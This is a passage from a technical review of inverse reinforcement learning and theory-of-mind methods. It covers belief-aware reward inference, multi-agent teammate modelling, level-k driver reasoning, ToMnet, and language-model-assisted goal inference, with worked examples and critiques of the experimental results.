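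It also isn't clear how much of BM-IRL's success comes from modelling the expert's beliefs. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and Bagnell (2024) tried different offline learning algorithms inside an IRL method and found that the better an algorithm was on its own, the better the IRL method worked. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly argues that ML-IRL's caution is separate from how it infers rewards and could be added to any other method. Wei and colleagues used a single setting of λ in their robot tests. They also didn't test a version with the same worst-case training but no inference from the expert's choices, so the good scores could come mostly from RAMBO.

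### An expert who is wrong

The experts in these tests were programs trained in the simulator, with the true reward, until they performed well. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, without building a model of how the world works. The experts therefore had no internal model to compare with BM-IRL's estimate. They had also learned to choose by soft values, as the method assumes. The results are good evidence of how well a learner performs with scarce data and in unfamiliar conditions. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work, which they say would require finding suitable priors.

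Some later work uses worse demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses programs from early in their training, on the grounds that experts make mistakes but still do better than chance. But a program at that stage lacks skill, which is different from being skilled but having a wrong model of the world.

When the demonstrator is misinformed, the accuracy prior works against the purpose of theory of mind. The earlier walker values coffee at 5 in the near café and 8 in the far one, but thinks the far café is open only half the time, when it is really open on 80 per cent of days. The path is worth 3.6 to this walker, who with β = 1 takes it on 20 per cent of mornings. If the observer knows what the near café is worth to the walker, but not the reward or the belief for the far one, any combination in which the far café's reward times its believed chance of being open equals 4 explains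 the choices equally well. A belief of 0.8 fits the recorded openings best, so any λ above zero selects that belief and a reward of 5. The observer concludes that the walker is well informed and likes both cafés equally.

The same thing can happen in much larger problems if the reward is flexible enough to offset any change in the internal model. The size of λ matters when something restricts the reward. In their grid, the reward could depend only on the square, and in the robot tests they capped the reward's size. If the observer in the café example already knew that the far café was worth 8, the estimated belief would be 0.51 with λ = 0.5, 0.63 with λ = 10 and 0.77 with λ = 100. The true value is 0.5, so the lowest λ gives the most accurate estimate here, the opposite of what happened in the grid.

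Watching for longer wouldn't correct these estimates. An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate, but Wei and colleagues compute their accuracy prior from the same recordings as the likelihood, so both grow with every recorded step and the balance between them never changes. It is as if the expert had learned how the world works from λ copies of the observer's own recordings. That is a fair assumption for a program trained in the same simulator, or perhaps for a driver with years of practice on the same roads, but a poor one for someone who last checked a café's opening hours two years ago.

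## Wu and colleagues: inferring the goals of teammates who are guessing each other's goals

A walker choosing a café has to guess whether it is open, and people who act together also have to guess what the others want. Suppose two friends can't phone each other before going for coffee. Each values having coffee together at 8 in the far café and 5 in the near one, and having coffee alone at 0. If each expects the other to go to the near café, both go there, and neither could do better by going elsewhere alone. An observer who studies each friend separately will wrongly conclude that both prefer the near café.

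Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own actions. Both friends going to the far café is another equilibrium. So the same rewards can produce different behaviour, depending on what each person expects of the other.

Multi-agent IRL infers a separate reward function for each member of a group from their joint behaviour. Many methods assume that the group is in equilibrium. They propose a reward for every agent, compute how agents with those rewards would behave together, compare that behaviour with the recordings and adjust the rewards. The rewards they infer depend on the kind of equilibrium they assume. Many reward functions can also explain the same equilibrium, and *DIML* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a central theme of the field.

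*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reduces the ambiguity in two ways. First, its agents choose with some randomness, which leaves only one possible equilibrium under the paper's assumptions. Second, the observer watches each agent in two groups. A new partner changes what an agent's actions lead to, much as the flood changed what the canal path led to. If the groups differ in the right way, the observer can recover a selfish agent's rewards up to an added constant. Some ambiguity can remain if the agent also cares about its partners' rewards, since someone who helps a colleague may want the result themselves or want the colleague to have it.

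Equilibrium methods usually also assume that everyone knows everyone else's rewards from the start. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Haochen Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath argue that people who have just met rarely have this knowledge. They may misjudge each other, and they change their behaviour as they learn, so their early and late actions may not fit a single equilibrium. The paper's method, MIRL-ToM, estimates what each teammate believed about the others at each moment.

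### Beliefs first, rewards second

MIRL-ToM starts from a short list of reward profiles, which are candidate reward functions that a teammate might have. In a rescue team, one profile might describe someone who mainly wants to search for victims and another someone who mainly wants to help colleagues. For each recorded action *a*, the observer updates the belief *b* over profiles *m* that a teammate would have formed by watching:

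$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m,\text{history})\;b(m)$$

Suppose a medic has called for help and is watching an explorer, who can choose from six actions. The medic considers three profiles equally likely: a cooperative explorer, one with exactly opposite goals, and one who acts at random. The explorer then steps towards the medic.

| Profile | Belief before | Chance of this step | Product | Belief after |
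|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.70 |
| Opposite goals | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.056 | 0.23 |

After another such step, the belief that the explorer is cooperative rises to 0.89. The chances in the third column come from PsychSim, a simulation framework in which each agent plans a few steps ahead while predicting what the others will do.

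The observer works out what a Bayesian reasoner would have concluded from the explorer's actions and attributes those conclusions to the medic, because nobody records what the medic thought. Teammates can have different priors, or see only what happens near them, but the researcher has to specify this in advance.

The second phase fits each agent's reward by maximum entropy IRL, using the beliefs from the first phase to simulate its teammates. To fit the medic's reward, the program does the following:

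1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Work out how a medic with these weights would act if the explorer behaved as the medic's beliefs at each step predict.
3. Simulate a set of missions and count how often each feature occurs.
4. Adjust the weights to bring these counts closer to the recorded ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

The beliefs affect the result through step 2. Before the explorer moves, the medic in the example thinks the explorer will step towards it with probability 0.24. This probability rises to 0.39 after the first step. A medic who wanders off to search may therefore care a lot about evacuating a victim but doubt that anyone will come to help. An observer who assumed that the medic knew the explorer's goals would use a probability of 0.5 throughout, and might conclude that the medic didn't care much about evacuation.

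The program fits each agent separately, so it never has to compute an equilibrium for the whole team, and it can fit the agents in parallel on different computers. However, the phases run in only one direction, so what the program learns about the explorer's reward in the second phase doesn't change its estimate of the medic's beliefs about the explorer, even if the two conflict.

### A medic and an explorer

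Haochen Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Two agents, a Medic and an Explorer, move around a grid without knowing where the victims are. Searching a square reveals whether it contains a victim, and the Medic then has to triage anyone found there. To evacuate a victim, both agents must be on the same square and choose to evacuate at the same time. Only the Medic can wait or call for help.

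Each agent's true reward was a weighted sum of features, and evacuation had the largest weight for both. The researchers generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps from agents who planned two steps ahead, chose with some randomness, and knew each other's rewards. In one trajectory, the Medic calls at step 4 and the Explorer comes towards it. At step 10, the Medic waits while the Explorer searches elsewhere, and at step 16 they evacuate a victim together.

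The observer did not know that the agents knew each other's rewards. The researchers compared four assumptions about what each agent believed of its teammate:

- The teammate certainly has its true rewards.
- The teammate certainly has the opposite of its true rewards.
- The teammate has its true rewards, the opposite rewards or no goals at all, and the agent updates its beliefs over these three profiles.
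- The teammate has no goals, cares only about the task or cares only about social aspects such as helping, and the agent updates its beliefs over these three profiles.

Under the third assumption, the beliefs clearly distinguished the true profile from random behaviour, and the opposite profile was very improbable by the end. Under the fourth, the Medic looked mainly task-oriented, while the Explorer looked about equally task-oriented and social.

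When the observer assumed opposite goals, the reward weights never settled. A Medic who expects its teammate to avoid evacuations can't plan a joint evacuation, yet the recordings contain almost three per trajectory. The program therefore made large changes to the weights to correct the mismatch, which produced another one in the next round. This failure would at least show a researcher that the assumption was badly wrong, whereas a milder mistake about the teammate might let the weights settle on a wrong answer without any warning.

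For the other three assumptions, the researchers simulated teams with the inferred rewards and added up the differences between the simulated and recorded feature counts. Some difference is inevitable with only 16 trajectories, so the last row gives the result for agents with the true rewards and different random numbers.

| Assumed beliefs about the teammate | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, with certainty | 4.52 | 3.06 |
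| True, opposite or random | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-focused or social | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| Sampling difference with the true rewards | 2.38 | 2.25 |

By comparison, agents with opposite goals differed from the recordings by 30.55 for the Medic and 14.84 for the Explorer. So the method recovered behaviour fairly well even when the list didn't include the true profile. It seems to have done better without the true profile, but the researchers didn't test whether this was more than chance. The Explorer's 1.26 is lower than the sampling difference for the true rewards, which suggests that gaps of a point or two mean little.

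### Similar behaviour from different rewards

The inferred weights were much further from the truth.

| Feature | True weight | Teammate's rewards known | True, opposite or random | Random, task-focused or social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medic** | | | | |
| Evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Being near a found victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
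| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Explorer** | | | | |
| Evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Going to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The Medic's true reward weight for evacuation was twenty times its weight for waiting, but the program inferred roughly equal weights. Agents with the true rewards wait for about nine of every 25 steps, often because they have nothing better to do until the Explorer arrives, and the program attributed much of this waiting to a reward for waiting itself. A designer who relied on the inferred weights might build an assistant that gives the Medic more opportunities to wait.

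This error comes from the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, which modelling beliefs about teammates doesn't remove. For the Explorer, going to a caller and evacuating usually happen together, so the program can shift weight from one to the other without changing the behaviour much. Wrong beliefs about the teammate can't explain the error, because it is just as large when the observer knows the Explorer's true rewards. Haochen Wu and colleagues describe the weights from both belief conditions as very close to those obtained with the teammate's true rewards. That is right for the Medic, whose weights differ by at most 0.06, but not for the Explorer, whose weight on evacuation falls from 0.76 to 0.17 or 0.30.

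Even the behaviour matched less well on a stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Identical agents score 0, and a Medic with opposite goals scores 0.25. The Medic inferred without the true profile scored 0.13, about halfway between, although its feature counts were fairly close. The researchers point out that this measure also depends on the overall size of the weights, which affects how random the choices are. The Explorer did much better, scoring 0.04, compared with 0.32 for an Explorer with opposite goals.

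The final test comes closest to the problem that motivated the method, because the demonstrators did not know each other's goals. Each began by considering it equally likely that its teammate had its true rewards, the opposite rewards or no goals, and updated these beliefs during the mission. The feature counts under the inferred rewards differed from those in the recordings by 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, close to the sampling differences in the earlier test. The paper reports only behaviour for this case, so it doesn't show whether the inferred rewards were any more accurate.

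These results show that the method can work when its assumptions are correct, and the tests were designed so that several of them were. The demonstrators were simulated, and the observer predicted their choices with the same PsychSim planner that had produced them. People don't all plan two steps ahead, and few update their opinions of colleagues exactly by Bayes' rule. The first phase would fail for someone who decided after one bad mission that the Explorer was useless and never reconsidered.

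The researchers also chose the profiles by hand, knowing the true weights. Even the list without the true profile contained parts of it, because the task-focused profile used the true weights on the task features and the social profile used the true weights on the social features. A researcher studying real rescue workers would not have these weights to build profiles from. Haochen Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method seems to depend heavily on the initial profiles. They suggest adding the inferred rewards to the list and running the method again until nothing changes. That could improve a rough list, but it might also reinforce an early mistake, such as inferring that a Medic enjoys waiting.

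### How deeply people reason about each other

The Explorer also has beliefs about the Medic, which may include a guess about what the Medic thinks of the Explorer, and so on. Full equilibrium methods assume that people can follow this chain indefinitely. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) instead assume that each person stops after a few steps, and infer how many.

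Their model defines levels of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and pursues the best immediate reward. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0 and responds accordingly. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Above level 0, drivers choose by the Boltzmann rule, with values that depend on what they expect the other drivers to do.

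The level matters because a difference in level can explain the same action as a difference in reward. Suppose a car has to merge into another driver's lane, and that driver speeds up. The driver may care little about safety, or may care about it a lot but expect the merging car to give way. Say a level-1 driver with ordinary concern for safety would speed up with probability 0.2, and a level-2 driver with the same concern would do so with probability 0.7. An observer who began with even odds on the two levels would, after seeing the driver speed up, put the chance of level 2 at 78 per cent. An observer who allowed only level 1 would have to treat the action as a slip or lower their estimate of the driver's concern for safety.

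The program repeats three steps. It computes how drivers at every level would behave under the current rewards, uses Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level in each recorded interaction, and then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded actions more probable on average over the levels.

Tian and colleagues trained the model on 30 real interactions in which one car had to merge into another's lane, and tested it on 15 more. They compared it with two other methods. One assumes every driver is at level 1. The other gives the drivers fixed roles as leader and follower, and runs IRL separately for each driver as though that driver already knew the path the other car would take. Each method then used the rewards it had inferred to regenerate both cars' paths in the test interactions.

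| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The level-1 model's mistakes are easy to understand. In one interaction, it had both drivers waiting for each other until the merging driver ran out of road, because each expected the other to keep going. In reality, the driver in the main lane slowed down and the merging driver took the gap.

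This test uses real drivers, a considerable advantage over the rescue test, but it has only 15 interactions, so the 20-point lead over the level-1 model amounts to about three interactions. The drivers' true rewards are also unknown. The method inferred that drivers with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort, while merging drivers balanced these against safety. The researchers find this plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But those drivers could equally care about safety and trust the merging car to stop, and the method is supposed to prevent this kind of confusion. The test supports using the rewards and levels together to predict traffic more strongly than it supports either alone.

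The model also keeps each driver's level fixed during an interaction, although the researchers noticed that some drivers seemed to compete briefly for an advantage at the start. It computes each driver's expectations from the other driver's actual reward function, so drivers can be wrong about how others think but not about what they want. MIRL-ToM lets teammates misjudge each other's goals, but the observer has to correctly assume how they plan.

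### Two people planning as one

People who know each other well may not need to guess much about each other's goals. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) treat such a pair as a single planner with shared goals and knowledge. This is simpler than modelling two people who model each other, and it lets an observer infer their relationship, which neither person has alone.

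The pair chooses between joint actions according to how much they want the outcome, how much effort it takes and how uncomfortable it feels. Discomfort depends on how exposed the action leaves them to each other and on their intimacy *I*, from 0 for a very formal relationship to 1 for a very close one:

$$U(a)= w_v\,d\,g(a)\;-\;w_e\,\text{effort}(a)\;-\;w_d\,\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here *d* is how much they want the outcome, *g*(*a*) is how fully the action achieves it, and the *w*s are weights. The number γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows.

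Suppose two people at a food truck share a burrito by taking bites from it in turn. They could have fetched a knife instead, which would have taken 1 unit of effort. Biting takes no effort but causes discomfort of 3 × (1 − *I*). Under a Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a close pair with *I* = 0.9 would bite with probability 0.67, and a formal pair with *I* = 0.1 would do so with probability 0.15. An observer who had thought close and formal pairs equally likely would now be 81 per cent sure that this pair is close. If the nearest knife was at another truck and took 3 units of effort to fetch, the observer would be only 62 per cent sure, because even a formal pair might not bother.

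Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements. In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about pairs who shared or didn't share something, and rated what they thought before and after learning what the pair did. Sharing a burrito bite by bite suggested a closer relationship, but less so if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to find. When participants already knew the relationship was formal, the same action suggested that the pair badly wanted the food. Other stories involved sharing a bed, a hairbrush or a secret.

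The model's predictions for stories left out of the fitting correlated with people's average changes of opinion at about 0.99. A standard inverse-planning model without discomfort could not infer relationships. A model that treated risky actions as direct signs of intimacy predicted the correct direction but missed the effects of desire and effort. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the model also predicted responses to the other stories well, with a correlation of 0.98, so the result doesn't depend on people's feelings about saliva.

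These correlations are between averages over many stories, which removes most of the disagreement between individual people. After seeing where the model went wrong, the researchers changed it to give more weight to some of the alternatives the pair could have chosen. The pairs were fictional, so the experiments, like those with the food trucks, test whether the model's judgments match people's, not whether either are right. The participants all lived in the United States, so the results provide little evidence about places where sharing a dish with a stranger is normal.

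A single planner also can't represent a pair who misunderstand each other. If one person offers a bite and the other accepts only out of politeness, the model treats this as a joint choice and infers intimacy. Chen and colleagues suggest modelling the two people's beliefs separately in such cases, which brings back the problem MIRL-ToM is meant to solve.

### Learning to recognise teammates

MIRL-ToM's way of modelling separate beliefs requires much more computation in larger teams. With three profiles, the number of possible situations to plan for rises from three with one teammate to 243 with five. Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025), in *ToMCAT*, raise this objection and criticise the fixed list of profiles, although Sequeira was one of MIRL-ToM's designers. Their system learns to recognise teammates from examples instead of updating explicit probabilities.

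In ToMCAT, one neural network uses a teammate's earlier episodes and last few actions to predict the teammate's next action and whether each of the teammate's reward weights is positive, negative or zero. A second network uses the first one's internal summary of the teammate to generate a plan for the whole team, and replans when events depart too far from that plan. ToMCAT estimates rewards only roughly, and the purpose is to improve cooperation.

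The researchers trained the network on 21,000 recorded games of Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. To produce these games, they still wrote seven reward profiles by hand, including a cook, a server and a follower who trails the other player. The network's predictions aren't limited to choosing one of the seven, but all its training data on teammates comes from them.

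ToMCAT played with partners trained by reinforcement learning, and each soup earned the team 20 points. It averaged 23.52 points per game when it had recordings of four earlier games by the same kind of partner. A version that planned without information about the partner or its own role averaged 10.88, and one that knew only its own role averaged 14.24. Pairs of agents who had trained together averaged 41.96, so recognising the partner closed only part of the gap between the uninformed versions and these pairs.

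Without earlier recordings, ToMCAT had to learn about its partner during the game, and its score fell to 12.52. That was not significantly better than the 10.64 scored by the version without any such information, and the version given only its own role scored higher, at 14.24. Yet the average probability the network assigned to the partner's true profile rose to as much as 0.89 during the game. Sequeira and colleagues think the score fell because the estimates were too poor early on, when the agents needed to coordinate, and because training had always included earlier recordings. Their partners were simulated too, and each had trained alongside an agent with ToMCAT's role, so they needed to adapt less than a stranger would.

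### When a guess about a teammate is good enough to act on

ToMCAT's partner could become fairly obvious without the team doing any better. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, explain why accuracy is a poor guide to whether acting on guesses about teammates will help. Suppose a program relies on guesses that are right with probability *a*. Put its performance on a scale where 0 is what the team achieves without any guesses and 1 is what it achieves with correct ones. If acting on a wrong guess contributes ℓ, which is negative when it does harm, the expected benefit is

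$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

For its guesses to help overall, the program has to be right more than half the time if a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, and more than three quarters of the time if a wrong guess loses three times as much. In one simulation, a coordinator assigned tasks to twelve workers who had hidden rules for choosing tasks. The accuracy needed rose from 66 to 78 per cent as the researchers raised the penalty for a bad assignment.

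This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. In the same task, programs trained to recognise the workers' rules were right only 42 to 53 per cent of the time, so they would all have failed an accuracy threshold. But acting on their guesses beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 tests, because they almost never made the kind of mistake that was penalised.

Teammates' errors can also be correlated. Suppose two teammates are each right about a colleague 80 per cent of the time, and a mission fails only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the mission fails 4 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, it fails 20 per cent of the time, although neither has become less accurate. If one error is enough to cause failure, making the same errors instead lowers the failure rate from 36 to 20 per cent.

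Beaumaster and Schrater found harmful shared errors in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and the others had to work out which. One program they tested, which resembles the first phase of MIRL-ToM, used Bayes' rule to infer each player's convention from how that player responded to hints. All the players then relied on its answer. In two settings, the program passed the accuracy threshold, but the team did worse than one that gave only hints that were safe under both conventions.

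Language models had the same problem. They read the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which conventions the players were following. For players whose behaviour provided some evidence, the error rate fell from 32 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini to 11 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. But the chance that three copies of the same model would all misread the same player fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the chance would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent. Using several different models made these joint errors somewhat less common, but some players were hard for every model to read.

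Beaumaster and Schrater propose measuring how much harm wrong guesses do, alone and in pairs, by inserting them into simulated games. They would then combine this with how often a program makes such errors together. In 20 repetitions on new data from the language-model tests, this procedure never approved a clearly harmful program, while an accuracy threshold approved about three per repetition. The procedure needs a simulator in which researchers can plant false beliefs, and it works less well when a program makes many related errors at once.

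They also tested a simpler precaution in Hanabi, in which players gave only safe hints to a teammate until they had some evidence of that teammate's convention. In all 30 settings they tried, this beat both doing nothing and acting on every guess. In the rescue mission, the equivalent would be a Medic who keeps searching until the Explorer does something that shows whether it will come when called.

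## Learned models: neural networks and language models in place of hand-written hypotheses

Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi players followed one of two conventions, so an observer could list every possibility in advance. Most of the methods so far need someone to write such a list, along with a choice model. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), which compares two ways of recognising what people intend, describes this dependence as a limitation of Bayesian approaches that makes them hard to use with open-ended instructions.

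The lists of hypotheses also grow quickly. A person can rank three restaurants in 6 ways, but ten restaurants in about 3.6 million. If the person may also be wrong about which of the ten are open, each ranking can be paired with 1,024 possible beliefs, for about 3.7 billion combinations. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training neural networks on the behaviour of many agents, and by using language models to write hypotheses as needed.

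### Learning from a population of agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early alternative, a neural network called ToMnet that has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past episodes into a few numbers that describe its character. The second uses the current episode so far to produce a similar summary of the agent's present state of mind. The third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next, which object it will end up taking and where it will spend its time. ToMnet learns by observing many agents and correcting its predictions, without being given a list of goals or a choice model.

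In the simplest experiment, each agent had its own fixed probabilities of choosing each of five moves. In one population, most agents made the same move nearly every time, and in another they varied much more. After a single move to the left, Bayes' rule gives a 96 per cent chance of another left move in the first population and 25 per cent in the second. ToMnet learned to make predictions close to these from examples alone.

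The network's probabilities were well calibrated for agents like those in its training, meaning that events it rated at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time. A network trained on the first population, however, will assign a 96 per cent probability to a move that an agent from the second will repeat only a quarter of the time. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that predictions got worse when they switched populations.

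In a second experiment, agents with different favourite objects planned perfect routes through small mazes. ToMnet does not output a reward, but when the researchers limited its description of each agent's character to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar descriptions. The network also learned to weigh an agent's preferences against the effort of walking. In a population where a fifth of the agents faced a large penalty for walking, it could use a single past path to predict what an agent would do next. It predicted that an agent that had walked a long way to an object would seek the same object again, and that one that had taken the nearest object would again take the nearest.

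Other agents had learned by trial and error and were competent but not optimal. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred from past behaviour which kind it was observing. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. A Boltzmann observer would have treated these habits as repeated random errors.

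The network also passed a test of false beliefs. An agent saw its favourite object, then had to visit another square before coming back for it, and the objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. ToMnet had access to the whole scene, yet it predicted that an agent too far away to notice the swap would return to the old spot, even when its training had included no swaps. This may only mean that the network had learned to ignore whatever happens far from an agent. To get explicit statements about beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They doubt that this would scale to the real world, where such reports are much scarcer.

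### Asking a language model for the hypotheses

Language models have read a great deal about what people want and how they go about getting it. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use this knowledge to replace the hand-written parts of a Bayesian observer. Their method, LAIP, works as follows:

1. Ask the language model for a list of hypotheses about what the agent wants, with a prior probability for each.
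2. Describe the agent's situation, including what it can see from where it stands.
3. For each hypothesis, ask the model how likely the agent would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true.
4. Look at what the agent does and update the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.
5. Return to step 2 with the results as the new priors.

In the full version, ordinary arithmetic does step 4. The language model supplies only the numbers that go into it.

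The first test adapts the food-truck scenes. An agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that it can't yet see. When it gets close enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, it turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The natural conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses, including this ranking, and all 20 started with equal probability.

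LAIP gave the expected preference 48.4 per cent. A single prompt that told GPT-4o to work through the problem step by step gave it 11.9 per cent, and a direct question gave it 1.2 per cent. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, managed 3.7 and 0.3 per cent, and grew more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food because that was what it finally ate. (Some of the other hypotheses were vague enough to fit the same walk, so 48.4 per cent is better than it looks.)

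When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, LAIP lowered the probability of the same hypothesis to 0.3 per cent. It moved 41.8 per cent of the probability to three hypotheses about random choice, changing plans or a lack of strong preferences, compared with 12.6 per cent for the direct question.

In the second study, Gelpí and colleagues used ten walks and seven language models, and compared the results with those of an exact Bayesian observer. The table shows how closely each method's probabilities correlated with the exact ones.

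| Language model | LAIP, computed posterior | LAIP, language model computes posterior | LAIP in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
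| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

The weaker models could judge single actions fairly well but couldn't combine the judgements. GPT-4o could do both, so doing the arithmetic for it didn't improve its results.

Gelpí and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's high correlation means its answers closely match human intuitions, since Baker and colleagues' model matched people on similar scenes. That is plausible, but they collected no human judgements of these walks. The exact observer also assumes that the agent takes the most efficient route to its favourite restaurant, apart from a 1 per cent chance of a random move. The agents in this test could lack information but hardly ever made careless moves.

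A harder test used 300 scenarios from MMToM-QA, a set of questions about a person searching for things in an apartment. With GPT-4, LAIP inferred the person's goal correctly 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for people. LAIP did best when the person had just updated a belief (80.4 per cent, against 65.0 for people). It gained least over GPT-4 alone when the person had a false belief, the case where an observer most needs a theory of mind. On those questions LAIP scored 46.6 per cent, against 42.7 for GPT-4 alone and 68.0 for BIP-ALM, an earlier system that combined a specially trained language model with a conventional planner.

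The third study left the possible actions open as well. Carol has to book a restaurant for a colleague's surprise party and has watched the colleague, Alice, choose food on four occasions. Alice picked Thai food once. On the other three occasions, circumstances such as illness or being in a small town with only fast food affected her choice. LAIP gave a probability of 37.1 per cent to a love of Thai or Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences. Asking the language model directly gave them 4.7 per cent, and gave 62.2 per cent to comfort food, home cooking and cheap meals.

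Alice's real action might not be among the six that the language model had imagined, so LAIP compared its description with each of theirs and gave the closest ones the most weight. However, similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar act, since "she ordered the curry" and "she sent back the curry" share most of their words. LAIP also rated Indian food almost as highly as Thai, although Alice had never chosen it. This was correct, but her choices gave little evidence for it. The example was a single story with four scenes, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

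LAIP infers goals, but its probabilities are only as good as the language model's judgements. If those judgements are too extreme, LAIP becomes overconfident, like an observer who sets β too high. Doing the arithmetic correctly can't fix this or recover a goal that was missing from the list. Gelpí and colleagues add that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and the observer could then become very sure of them.

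### What newer systems can do

Newer language models easily solve some of the puzzles that the older models in these tests failed. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated where a character would think an object was after it had been moved to another container. GPT-5 gave almost 100 per cent to the container that fitted the character's belief, even at its lowest setting for reasoning effort. GPT-4o gave that container 43 to about 77 per cent, depending on the version of the story, and GPT-4o mini gave it only 12 to 35 per cent.

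Longer sequences of behaviour are harder. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a formal description of a problem, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, a list of possible goals, and some of an agent's actions. They asked the models to give each goal a probability, and compared them with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a given goal must include. The program picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks completed.

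| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, which inflates the language models' scores in the top row. Given a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 named between four and five goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3.

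GPT-4o did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it, so it seems to have relied on which goals sounded likely. GPT-5.4 did use the evidence, but less well than the much smaller GPT-OSS. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, which may have hurt models that did little reasoning beforehand. Newer models may well do better. The models' explanations were also overconfident when they had seen few actions, which suggests poor calibration. Gusmão and colleagues left out recordings that contained wrong actions, so the test didn't measure how the models would handle such mistakes.

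Better record-keeping can help as much as a better model. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, keep a separate record of what each character saw, did and heard. Their system, PIP-ToM, then adjusts a Bayesian model's scores using only evidence that is relevant to the question and was available to the character concerned. In stories where an object moved out of a character's sight, the records raised accuracy about the character's beliefs from 22 to 99 per cent. Without them, the system located the object correctly but wrongly attributed that knowledge to the character.

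PIP-ToM scored 95 per cent on MMToM-QA with GPT-4o. This isn't directly comparable with LAIP's 67.5 per cent, which came from an older model and only the goal questions. Liao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting the scores for what a character could know. This correction doesn't show that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time.

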